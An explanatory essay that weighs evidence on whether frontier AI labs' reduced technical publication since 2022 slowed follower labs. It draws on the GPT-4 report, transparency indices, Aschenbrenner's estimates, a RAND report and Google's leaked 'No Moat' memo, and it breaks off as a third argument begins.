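# Did Frontier AI Labs' Reduced Publication Since 2022 Slow Their Followers?

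## What the leading labs stopped publishing

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. *Frontier labs* are developers whose best model is among the most capable of its time, and the usual examples are OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Until about 2022, some of these companies published long papers on how they had built their models. They now disclose much less, so *follower labs*, the companies and universities that try to match a capability a frontier lab has already shown, have less information to work with than before. It is hard to tell whether this slowed them down, because nobody can observe how fast they would have moved had the papers kept coming.

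### How developers build a language model

The core of the program is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. Training sets those numbers. It starts with *pretraining*, usually the largest stage. The developer splits an enormous body of text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and has the network predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the parameters so that the actual next tokens would have received a higher probability. Over hundreds of billions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts, and a good deal of programming and mathematics.

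A pretrained model can continue a text, but it makes a poor assistant until developers improve it through *post-training*. They may train it on sample conversations or use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. More recently, developers have also rewarded models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

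*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For the common type of model, pretraining takes roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *Experiment compute* is the computing a lab uses beforehand on trials that decide how the final run should go. Those trials produce the *recipe*, the full set of choices behind a model.

Papers vary in how much of this they disclose. A paper can describe the model's architecture (how the layers of the network connect), its size, and training settings such as how much to adjust the parameters at each step. It can list the data sources, their proportions and the filters the lab applied. It can also explain the post-training method and report failed trials. Papers seldom report failures, even though doing so would help readers avoid repeating them. The developer can also release the training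 code and the weights. An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone can download. Its developer may not explain how it was made, so researchers reserve *fully open* for models released with their weights, data, code and recipe.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In May 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. It gave the number of parameters, number of layers, main settings and training compute for each size of model they had built. The largest had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. A filtered crawl of the web made up 60 per cent of the training mix, and the rest came from a second collection of web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. The paper put the largest model's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which readers could check by assuming six operations per parameter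 per token, giving 3.15 × 10²³. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training code, and it never identified the two book collections.

Google went further in April 2022 with the paper on PaLM, a model of 540 billion parameters. Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues explained each change they had made to the standard architecture, itemised the 780 billion tokens of training data and named the hardware, 6,144 of Google's own chips. They also described a problem that any lab planning an expensive run of its own would want to know about. On about 20 occasions during the largest run, the model's prediction error suddenly jumped, and the team went back to a saved copy and skipped the next few hundred batches of data.

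In May 2023, the *Washington Post* made public a change in Google's publication policy. It reported that in February, within three months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT, Google's longtime head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told research staff that the company would share papers only after it had turned the findings into products. Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers, according to two people who knew what he had said at the meeting. The account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, but it does show that a senior manager at a frontier lab believed publication had helped a rival and acted on that belief.

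The clearest break came in March 2023 with OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A *technical report* is a document that a developer releases with a model, without peer review, and it may or may not explain how the model works. OpenAI confirmed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that GPT-3 and PaLM also use. The model was pretrained on both public and licensed data, then fine-tuned with RLHF. OpenAI gave no further details about "architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method, or similar", citing competition and the safety implications of large models. It promised to share more with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

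Size, compute and data can often be worked out from one another, as the GPT-3 arithmetic shows, so a lab that wants to hide one of them has reason to hide them all. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final error on a collection of the company's own code by fitting a curve, *L(C) = aCᵇ + c*, to much smaller models, where *C* is training compute and *c* is the error that no amount of compute would remove. The prediction was accurate, even though the small models had used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. But OpenAI rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4 sits at 1, so readers can see that the curve is smooth but not how much compute any point on it represents.

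Rivals still learned something from the GPT-4 Technical Report. It reported that GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. OpenAI also wrote that this ability seemed to come mainly from pretraining, since the model did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after RLHF. That gave rivals a hint about where to spend money.

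Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that same week that the main reason for the decision was competition. GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a long time to build, he said, and many other companies wanted to do the same thing. He considered safety less pressing at the time but expected it to become more important. Asked about OpenAI's early openness, he said the company had been wrong.

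| Kind of information | What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-3 (2020) | What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, dimensions, differences from GPT-2 | A Transformer |
| Size | 175 billion parameters | Nothing |
| Settings | Most of the main ones | Nothing |
| Training compute | A figure for each model size | A relative scale only |
| Data | Sources and proportions, with two book collections unidentified | Partly public, partly licensed |
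| Code | None for training | None for training; a toolkit for testing models |
| Post-training method | Not applicable (a pretrained model only) | RLHF, with a partial account of safety training |
| Failed trials | Little, apart from a bug in the data filter | Little, apart from test questions that slipped into the training data |
| Weights | Withheld | Withheld |

OpenAI released the weights of neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 (last row), although people often describe 2023 as the year it closed its models. The change was that the GPT-4 report, unlike the GPT-3 paper, did not explain how the model was built. Outsiders have had to infer GPT-4's design, probably a mixture of many smaller networks, from leaks and guesswork.

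Google's documents changed in the same way. Its PaLM 2 report, published in May 2023, stated that the largest PaLM 2 model was smaller than the largest PaLM model but used more training compute, without giving the model's size or the amount of compute. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind, reported that the lab had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that authors now had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. An embargo restricts followers less than never publishing, because they still get the method later. How much a six-month delay harms a follower depends on how far behind it already is.

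### Attempts to measure the change

Most of the evidence so far consists of a few documents and two newspaper reports. Some researchers have tried to count.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they tell the public. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices and gathered the information themselves for six that did not, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. The average score was about 40 out of 100, compared with 37 in the first edition (October 2023) and 58 in the second (May 2024). IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data and training compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about.

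Changes in the average score are less informative than they look, because the method changed with each edition. For the first edition, the team used only what companies had already made public. For the second, it invited companies to submit reports, and they supplied new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For the third, it rewrote the indicators and added companies it had not scored before. Changes at single companies are a better guide, though the rewritten indicators affect these too. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6 and Anthropic 5, while Meta lost 29 and Mistral, a French developer, lost 37. On this index, the frontier labs' scores therefore fell less than the average, which dropped 18 points. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, revealed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³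 FLOP) but not in 2025.

A lab can also score high without publishing a useful recipe for its model. Only 34 of the 100 indicators concern how the model is made, and those include energy use and the instructions given to data workers. The rest cover matters such as usage policies and effects on the economy. Rivals closely read the papers on training methods from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, yet it belongs to a group of three open-weight developers that averaged 30.

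In July 2026, Stanford professor John Ioannidis, Quentin Loisel and Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco posted a preprint, *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, that counted the papers published by 317 AI companies worth at least $1 billion. It has not been peer reviewed. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies (52.4 per cent) had never led a published paper, while 16 accounted for 59.9 per cent of the group's papers and 92 per cent of its citations. The companies led about 950 of the 919,486 AI papers that appeared worldwide in 2025. The correlation between a company's valuation and its number of papers was close to zero (0.017), so investors do not seem to penalize companies for publishing little.

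The study's design suits a question about scientific accountability better than one about frontier labs. OpenAI is the most-cited company in the sample, with 39.4 per cent of citations, but cumulative citation counts favour older papers, so a lab that stopped publishing in 2023 can keep its rank for years. The sample excludes Google because it is not a startup. A company whose staff only contribute to university-led papers gets a count of zero. The study also leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where frontier labs now publish most of what they disclose.

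A larger problem is that neither effort has a baseline. The index began seven months after the GPT-4 report, and the Ioannidis study's published totals combine the years. The evidence that disclosure fell after 2022 therefore comes mainly from comparing documents, GPT-3's with GPT-4's and PaLM's with PaLM 2's. The differences are large enough that a better index would be unlikely to change the conclusion.

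### A partial reversal in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published previously withheld figures on how well its pretrained models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, predict a set of the company's own code that it keeps out of training. The figures appeared as a chart in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Frontier labs usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

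The measure is *log-perplexity*, the same quantity as the prediction error in the GPT-4 chart. It is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in the test set, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. Pachocki gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and writes that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. He expects further new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If his figures use natural logarithms, as is customary, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47, and would reach about 50 per cent in that range.

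Pachocki disclosed no other technical details, leaving out parameter counts, training compute, data sources and methods. He attributes the steep improvement of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to AI automating the work. He acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but accepts this because he wants labs to agree on safety limits that use this kind of measure.

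Rivals can still learn from a bare curve. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out how close GPT-4 is on the curve to GPT-5.2, a model almost three years newer. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A follower deciding in 2024 whether to spend on a bigger pretraining run would have wanted to know that. The conclusion is uncertain, because OpenAI changed the way it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort the comparison, and the test set is small and consists only of code. Pachocki himself notes that the measure doesn't capture gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps before answering.

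Microsoft soon reported its own figure, 0.819, for a pretrained model called MAI-2 Base, which it placed near the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could compare them because it uses OpenAI's tokens and had access to OpenAI's test set. Labs without that access can see OpenAI's curve but cannot place their own models on it.

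## The case that withholding slowed followers

Many people at the frontier labs think that the missing papers have cost their rivals a good deal of time. Their argument has four premises:

1. Frontier labs know things about building models that followers do not.
2. A follower can find these things again only by spending experiment compute, staff and months.
3. A published paper would have spared the follower much of that expense, so each result a lab keeps back buys it a lead.
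4. The leads add up, because the lab finds new results before followers have rediscovered the old ones.

If all four premises hold, followers are further behind than they would have been if the labs had kept publishing. Each premise is plausible in a weak form, but people who accept them can still disagree about how big the lead is and how long it lasts.

### What the labs know, and what it costs to find again

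*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that draws on the views of 20 experts, is the most careful recent account of the labs' private knowledge. It defines "algorithmic insights" as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems, whether in pretraining, in post-training or when the finished model runs. The report argues that an insight can be worth more than a stolen model because a lab can use it again in every model it trains. In its example, a rival that had learned the core techniques of RLHF before a 2017 paper described them would have had no chatbot to sell, but could have made all its later language models far more useful.

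Dario Amodei, who co-wrote that paper and now runs Anthropic, called such gains "compute multipliers" in a January 2025 essay. With a 2x multiplier, a lab can spend $5 million to reach a coding score that used to cost $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds many of these multipliers, mostly small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x.

That March, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". A secret could be worth that much if it doubled training efficiency for a lab that would otherwise spend $200 million on a training run. The same secret would save a university with $1 million to spend only half a million, and some techniques only help at a scale that no university reaches. A secret's value therefore depends on who lacks it.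 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about theft, noting that a training recipe is worth little to anyone without the compute, data and engineers to carry it out.

Rediscovering a method is expensive because most ideas fail. A lab tries a change on small models and, if it helps, checks that it still helps on larger ones. A good paper shows readers which changes passed these tests. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of its V3 model, a figure that excluded earlier research and trials. Analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That hardware serves many projects, so not all of that sum went into developing V3, but the final run was clearly a small part of the cost of developing it.

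A paper would not have saved followers all of this, because even with a full recipe they must write the software, collect the data and track down their own mistakes. The knowledge gap is also smaller than the number of secrets suggests. If every frontier company regularly finds multipliers, as Amodei says, some companies must be finding the same ones without knowing it. A result gives a lab a lead only if the follower hasn't found it or something as good.

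### Aschenbrenner's estimate

The best-known estimate of what labs' algorithmic secrets are worth comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that if American labs could defend these secrets, the advantage "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". By that estimate, a rival without them would need 10 to 100 times as many chips to keep up. He guessed that US export controls on AI chips, by comparison, raise Chinese labs' compute costs about threefold.

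He derived the estimate from the speed at which methods improve, which he discusses in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, another essay in the series. Researchers had measured how much compute it took to reach a fixed score on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. Between 2012 and 2021 the amount fell by about half an order of magnitude a year, or 3.2x. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found a similar rate for language models between 2012 and 2023. Aschenbrenner extended the trend for four years after GPT-4 and got a gain of about 100x by the end of 2027, with a plausible range from 10x to 1,000x. One lab's advantage over another then depends on how many years of methods separate them:

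*advantage* = 10^(0.5 × *years ahead*)

A two-year lead gives 10x and a four-year lead gives 100x. He expected American labs to be "years ahead" by default, provided they kept their secrets. He thought better post-training, tools and step-by-step reasoning would add gains about as large, which he did not include in these figures.

Aschenbrenner also thought that extra chips could not make up for some secrets. Labs were running out of internet text, so larger models would stop improving unless someone found a new way to train them, probably with reinforcement learning or model-generated text. A follower without the new method would be stuck however much compute it had.

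Plenty of companies had built good models by 2024, but Aschenbrenner attributed this to a public recipe. The basic idea of training ever larger Transformers on internet text had been published, as had many refinements, including DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" result on how to divide compute between model size and the amount of data. He put the efficiency gain from Chinchilla at 3x or more, which by his estimate was about a year of progress. Once the leading labs stopped publishing, he expected the gaps between labs, between countries, and between open and closed models to widen within a couple of years.

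The estimate dates from 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and it was a forecast about secrets that labs had mostly yet to discover. Its weakest step, already visible in 2024, is turning the field's rate of improvement into one lab's lead. The rate of 3.2x a year comes mostly from a period when labs published, so it measures how fast the field improved while labs read each other's papers. Aschenbrenner has to assume that one lab could keep up this pace alone while its followers found almost nothing. He concedes that the language-model figure has wide error bars, and that it misses recent gains because the labs stopped publishing them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still use this rate in 2026, but they take it from the same Epoch data, so their report does not independently confirm it.

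The estimate is also hard to apply to unpublished papers because the 10x to 100x is what the secrets would be worth if they stayed secret, and Aschenbrenner wrote the essay because he believed they were leaking. By his account, thousands of employees had access to them, people talked about them at San Francisco parties, and a Chinese company could hire anyone who knew them. If he was right, well-connected followers lost little when the papers stopped. University groups and small open labs would have lost more, because insiders were unlikely to tell them the secrets.

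ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by about six to seven months, and would trail by 13 to 14 without the advantages of following closely. Those advantages include *distillation* (training a model on the outputs of another), buying the same specialised training data for less, reading blog posts, and spying. The estimate supports the claim that knowledge is worth months to a follower. But it concerns knowledge that still reaches followers, so it is little help in judging what the papers labs stopped publishing would have added.

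### Whether the leads add up

Compute multipliers compound, so four of 1.2x and one of 2x together give about 4x. Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the cost of a given level of intelligence was falling by about the same factor each year. In practice the combined gain from several multipliers is often smaller, because two techniques may remove the same inefficiency, and a lab that has one then gains little from the other.

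Leads are also temporary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call how long an insight stays valuable its "shelf life". It ends when something better comes along or another developer finds the same thing, and they think it can last from weeks to years. They do not try to put a value on any particular insight.

How long secrets last matters more to the argument than how many there are. Suppose a frontier lab improves its methods by 3.2x a year, publishes none of it, and followers work out each improvement after six months. The lab's methods are then always six months ahead, which is worth 1.8x in compute. This lead stays constant because followers rediscover old secrets as fast as the lab finds new ones. If secrets lasted one year, the lead would be worth 3.2x, and to reach Aschenbrenner's range they would have to last two to four years. The claim that leads add up therefore holds only up to a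 limit, unless secrets become harder to rediscover or the frontier lab improves faster.

Aschenbrenner cites quantitative trading firms as evidence that secrets can last. People in the business told him that they could destroy their firm's edge in an hour's conversation with a competitor, yet these firms keep their edge for years. The comparison is less encouraging for AI labs than he suggests, because trading firms do not sell a product that outsiders can query all day, the way they can query a chatbot. Many trading firms also bind departing staff with non-compete agreements, which courts in California, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, generally refuse to enforce.

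### Withholding as evidence of value

A separate argument is that labs withhold research even though they lose something by doing so. Publishing brings prestige and helps with hiring, since researchers build careers on papers. OpenAI lost some prestige at once. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reported that computer scientists were joking that the company should change its name. One of them, Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI, thought people could "call it shut on 'Open' AI". Lab leaders know what is in the papers they hold back, so if they accept these losses, they presumably think the contents are worth more. Sutskever and Dean both cited rivals as the reason for withholding.

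This is fair evidence of what managers believe, but weak evidence of how much time followers lose. The cost of withholding may be modest, because a lab can offer researchers more money in place of papers. Managers may also overvalue their secrets, because they know how much work each result took but not how quickly a rival would have found a substitute. Competition encourages secrecy too, because a lab that publishes while its rivals do not gives away results and gets none back. All the labs could end up withholding results even if each secret were worth very little.

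Labs can also withhold information for reasons other than slowing competitors. Authors and newspapers have sued AI companies for training on copyrighted work, and a list of sources would help the plaintiffs. Companies therefore have a good reason to hide training data even if the list would not help a competitor. The lawsuits do not explain why OpenAI hid GPT-4's size and architecture, so that secrecy is better evidence that the company feared imitation. Public relations may play a part, since a company that guards $100 million secrets sounds impressive to investors.

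Lab leaders' statements about the value of secrets need similar care. Amodei gave his figure while asking the US government to help protect companies like his from spies. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that in September 2026 he called for tighter limits on chip sales and unauthorised distillation, and for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". He may well be right, but he has an interest in governments believing that the secrets are valuable.

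### The argument from silence

Outsiders learn of a lab's secret technique mainly when a follower finds and publishes it, or when the lab describes it once it no longer matters. The known cases therefore leave out techniques that are still secret. The delay in known cases, usually a matter of months, should understate how much withholding slowed followers, just as survival times estimated only from patients who have already died are too short.

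The bias is real, and it is worse because some insights are more visible than others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that outsiders can easily spot the idea of a reasoning model, for example, while a subtle training trick may leave no sign at all. Well-known cases of rapid imitation will therefore tend to involve ideas that users could see.

The argument becomes impossible to disprove, though, if its supporters can always suppose that there are more secrets nobody has found. Test performance limits how much they can attribute to such secrets, because if hidden techniques make a frontier lab's models much better, those models should stay ahead on tests even when nobody can say why. The performance gap between the frontier lab and a follower with similar compute is a rough measure of everything the follower doesn't know, including the secrets nobody has identified.

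The gap between leader and follower is only a rough measure of how much withholding slowed followers. It can understate the effect if a follower caught up by spending more or by distilling the leader's model, because the secrecy then cost the follower money without delaying it. The frontier lab may also be using a better model internally than the one it sells. The gap can also overstate the effect, since part of it may come from better data or more experienced staff, which a paper would not have passed on.

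### What this view predicts

The main prediction is that followers' capabilities lagged longer where labs withheld the details than where they published them. Lags should also have grown after early 2023, as unpublished results built up, and then levelled off once older secrets started to become known. Among withheld results, followers should have been quickest to match those they could infer from using the product, and slowest to match those they could not, such as training settings or data filtering methods. For a result that Google publishes after its reported six-month embargo, the delay should be about six months plus the time needed to reproduce it, unless followers find it sooner independently.

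Aschenbrenner's multiples can be converted into rough time lags. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year and that better methods add a gain of about threefold, for a combined rate of roughly 15x a year. At that pace, a follower with as many chips as the leader would be about ten months behind if its disadvantage were 10x, and about twenty months behind if it were 100x. If secrets last only six months, the 1.8x disadvantage amounts to a lag of two or three months, which would be hard to detect among the other differences between labs.

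Tests of these predictions could mislead in two ways. Labs have most reason to hide results that are hard to find, so followers could take longer to match hidden results even if publication made no difference. Frontier labs also used to learn from each other's papers, so secrecy may have slowed them too. In that case, followers would have lost time without falling further behind. The fairest test compares results of similar difficulty and followers with similar compute. If followers matched the hidden results about as quickly as the published ones, withholding probably slowed them little.

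## The case that withholding made little difference

Other people, some with close contacts inside the labs, think followers would have moved at about the same pace had the papers kept coming. They accept that frontier labs keep things back, but think these things matter less than the labs suppose. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Researchers had published the main ideas behind today's models before 2023.
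2. A released product shows followers what is possible, and so where to look.
3. Able teams that know where to look find methods that work about as well.
4. Compute remains scarce, so a follower's compute decides how far behind it is.

On this account, a follower's success depends on having enough chips, whether or not it has the paper.

### What people inside the labs know

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris estimated the value of the labs' private knowledge. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, and often talks to staff at frontier labs. He guessed that the information from a job at OpenAI or Anthropic would be as useful to him as learning now everything he would otherwise learn as an outsider over the next 2.5 months. His guess is close to the median view of the company staff he asked.

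He doesn't think AI companies have "that much secret sauce". He points out that open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, although their developers have less compute and worse data. He ranks inside knowledge of algorithms and architecture as historically less important than inside knowledge of safety work or of unreleased models' abilities.

That ranking is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shlegeris was asking what would help him make AI go well. He writes that none of the publicly known architecture changes since GPT-1 matter for understanding AI alignment, the problem of getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend, but a rival lab would care a great deal about a change that halved its training bill. The 2.5-month figure also depends on his contacts. He hears rumours, and researchers occasionally tell him things that look like leaks of important secrets, so a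 university group without such contacts would gain more from a job inside a lab.

He also lists exceptions. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla result before DeepMind published it, and OpenAI was at first secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models that reason step by step. In a footnote he adds that open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation, so the small gap in ability understates how far behind their algorithms are. This weakens his main evidence, though perhaps not by much. One researcher told Scientific American, in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, that other labs' replications suggest DeepSeek's reasoning recipe works without OpenAI's outputs.

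### From a product to a method

By the end of 2022, a follower could read about the Transformer, the size and settings of GPT-3, the Chinchilla result and the use of RLHF on language models. Many of the engineering tricks DeepSeek used weren't new, according to Wendy Chang of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, quoted in *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. But she called it a remarkable feat to combine them into a cutting-edge model. A lab can't learn which ideas work together just by reading the public papers, and that knowledge is much of what a recipe adds.

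Released products give followers some of the guidance that labs no longer publish. A follower that knows something can be done will spend months on it with less fear of a dead end. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead, other labs work out the key advances from what they can see, and the gap closes. Sometimes the clues come before the product. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI's paper on rewarding individual steps of reasoning and its hiring of the researcher Noam Brown both pointed towards the reasoning model it released in September 2024.

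Followers can learn from a product only after its release, however. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, Shlegeris notes, so rivals had nothing to examine during that time. He thinks competition now pushes labs to release sooner, but that a company with a solid lead could wait. Finished applications, such as coding agents, also reveal less than a plain chatbot, because users can't be sure what the underlying model is doing.

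Three labs found the Chinchilla result separately, which is good evidence that capable teams converge. But Google's PaLM team, which had plenty of chips and expertise, trained its largest model on only about 1.4 tokens per parameter, when DeepMind's result called for about 20. This suggests that some capable teams don't converge, or don't do so in time. If DeepMind had withheld the result, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, labs outside those three would have gone on wasting compute until they found the mistake themselves.

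### Compute as the bottleneck

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his company's problem was US export controls on advanced chips and had never been funding. DeepSeek had begun with a stockpile of 10,000 Nvidia A100s and needed more to compete. Liang was in a good position to know, though a founder would be unlikely to tell a reporter if his researchers lacked ideas.

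Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a figure it labels speculative, and that most of the leading open-weight models of 2025 and early 2026 took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴. One of those models, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, used about one-eleventh of GPT-5's compute. It scored 148.2 on Epoch's index of general capability in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0.

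This comparison supports only part of the case. Moonshot evidently had good methods, whatever OpenAI had kept back. But if compute decided the lag, Moonshot should have been further behind. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate a threefold yearly gain from better methods, which would have given Moonshot about 1.7x over the lag, far short of 11x. Distillation may account for some of the rest, as may heavier training on the kinds of tasks that tests measure, and the figure for GPT-5 could be wrong.

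### The "No Moat" memo

The best-known statement of this view came from inside Google. According to *‘We have no secret sauce’* (Love, Metz and Alba, 2023), Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, posted a document on an internal system in early April 2023, and colleagues shared it thousands of times. The text leaked, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, with a note that they disagreed with it. In business, a moat is an advantage that competitors can't easily copy.

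Sernau was reacting to events of the previous month, when someone leaked the weights of LLaMA, a model that Meta shared only with approved researchers. Within weeks, outsiders had turned it into chatbots and run it on laptops. They relied on LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added numbers, cutting the cost of adapting a model to around $100. Sernau wrote that open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

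He concluded that Google had "no secret sauce", that people would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were comparable, and that giant models were slowing the company down. He also predicted that open-source alternatives would eventually eclipse OpenAI unless it changed its stance.

Most of this has not held up. Cloutier and colleagues later ran the models of that period on four tests of the time. The largest version of Llama 2, the successor Meta released that summer, got a combined score of 39.9, against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open models didn't close that gap until July 2024, with a giant model of 405 billion parameters. People did pay, and the same article puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. Sernau was closer to right about demand for open models, since Fireworks, a company that runs them for customers, now processes over 40 trillion tokens a day.

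Sernau also pointed out that the modern internet runs on open source. RedMonk (2026), a software industry analyst firm, instead groups AI models with operating systems, where closed products led and open ones followed. It describes frontier models as universally closed.

OpenAI changed its stance a little. In January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was on the wrong side of history about openness, as Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reported. That August it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scores 140.8 on Epoch's index. GPT-5, released two days later without its weights, scores 150.0. Google now gives away the weights of small models, as Sernau had urged. Meta, which he called the one clear winner, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a service.

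The memo is also poor evidence about the effect of withholding papers. The outsiders Sernau admired had Meta's weights, so they could skip pretraining, the most expensive stage. They showed how much people can do with a good model once they have it, but not how fast they could have built one without published instructions.

### Few secrets or leaky secrets

Sernau claimed that Google had no secret sauce, and also that secrecy was pointless because OpenAI kept hiring Google's senior researchers, who took what they knew with them. These claims are in tension, because the departures would have mattered only if Google had something worth knowing.

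Both claims imply that withholding papers did little to hold rivals back, but they have different implications for stricter secrecy. Searching staff laptops and splitting teams into sealed groups would gain a lab nothing if it has few secrets, but might work if it has many and they leak. Sernau allowed for the second possibility when he wrote that secrecy was moot "until we stem that tide" of departures. Aschenbrenner also believed the secrets were leaking, so he wanted the labs to protect them better.

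AI researchers certainly move between companies a lot. The introduction to Core Memory's interview with OpenAI's research chief, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), refers to "constant recruiting raids" on his staff. Fortune reported in August 2026 that Jeff Dean, who had told Google's researchers in 2023 to hold back their papers, was leaving the company along with several other prominent researchers. Shlegeris says he often gets good gossip about one AI company from friends at another.

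Leaks have limits, though. Labs restrict what each employee can see, and Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee's knowledge is somewhat more than halfway between that of an outsider like him and that of the chief executive. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about its reasoning method, which would mean a major secret stayed inside the lab without much effort to keep it.

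Leaks also don't reach everyone. One commenter on Shlegeris's post had the impression that labs have kept many trade secrets out of public research, and that far more pass between labs than from labs to open-source developers. The commenter couldn't reconcile this with how close open models are to closed ones, and wondered whether distillation played a larger part or the secrets mattered less than they seemed. Another commenter thought the closed labs' lead came mostly from compute. These anonymous remarks deserve little weight, but the closeness of open models does need explaining.

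### Fast compared with what

Cloutier and colleagues find that open models take about half as long to catch up in each new era, which is hard to reconcile with ever-growing leads. But we can't tell from this how long they would have taken with published recipes. If a follower matches a frontier result in six months without a paper and would have done so in three with one, withholding has doubled the delay, even though six months looks quick and people would cite it as proof that secrecy fails.

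The third and fourth premises are also in tension. Able teams find similar methods by running trials, and trials use compute. If followers lack compute, a paper that saves them a hundred failed experiments helps them more than it helps anyone else. The two premises are therefore compatible only if rediscovery takes little compute. That may be true when a lab's product narrows the search or when small models are enough to test an idea. It is less likely for techniques that only show their value in very large runs.

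### Lags that follow compute

If withholding made little difference, a follower's lag should depend on its compute, not on what the leader published. A lab with plenty of chips should catch up quickly even if it has to work out the training methods itself, while full knowledge of those methods should not be enough for a lab with few chips to catch up. Lags should not have grown after early 2023 unless the compute gap also grew.

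The length of the lag can't show whether withholding slowed followers, because a follower with equally good methods but a tenth of the compute would trail by about as long as one with equal compute and methods a tenth as efficient. Separating the two effects requires cases where compute changed but disclosure didn't, or the reverse.

If frontier labs have many secrets but those secrets leak, a lab that hires their former staff should catch up faster than an equally well-equipped lab that doesn't, and followers should lag further behind once frontier labs stop the leaks.

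## The case that withholding moved open research elsewhere

A third group thinks the lag between leaders and followers is the wrong thing to look at, because the main change is in who leads open research and whose methods everyone else uses. They argue that when OpenAI and Google stopped explaining their models, other companies, many of them Chinese, published in their place and gained the users, recruits and influence that used to go to American labs. Followers still had papers to read and models to adapt, so they may have lost little time. The whole field may also have slowed, because labs that keep results to themselves end up solving the same problems separately.

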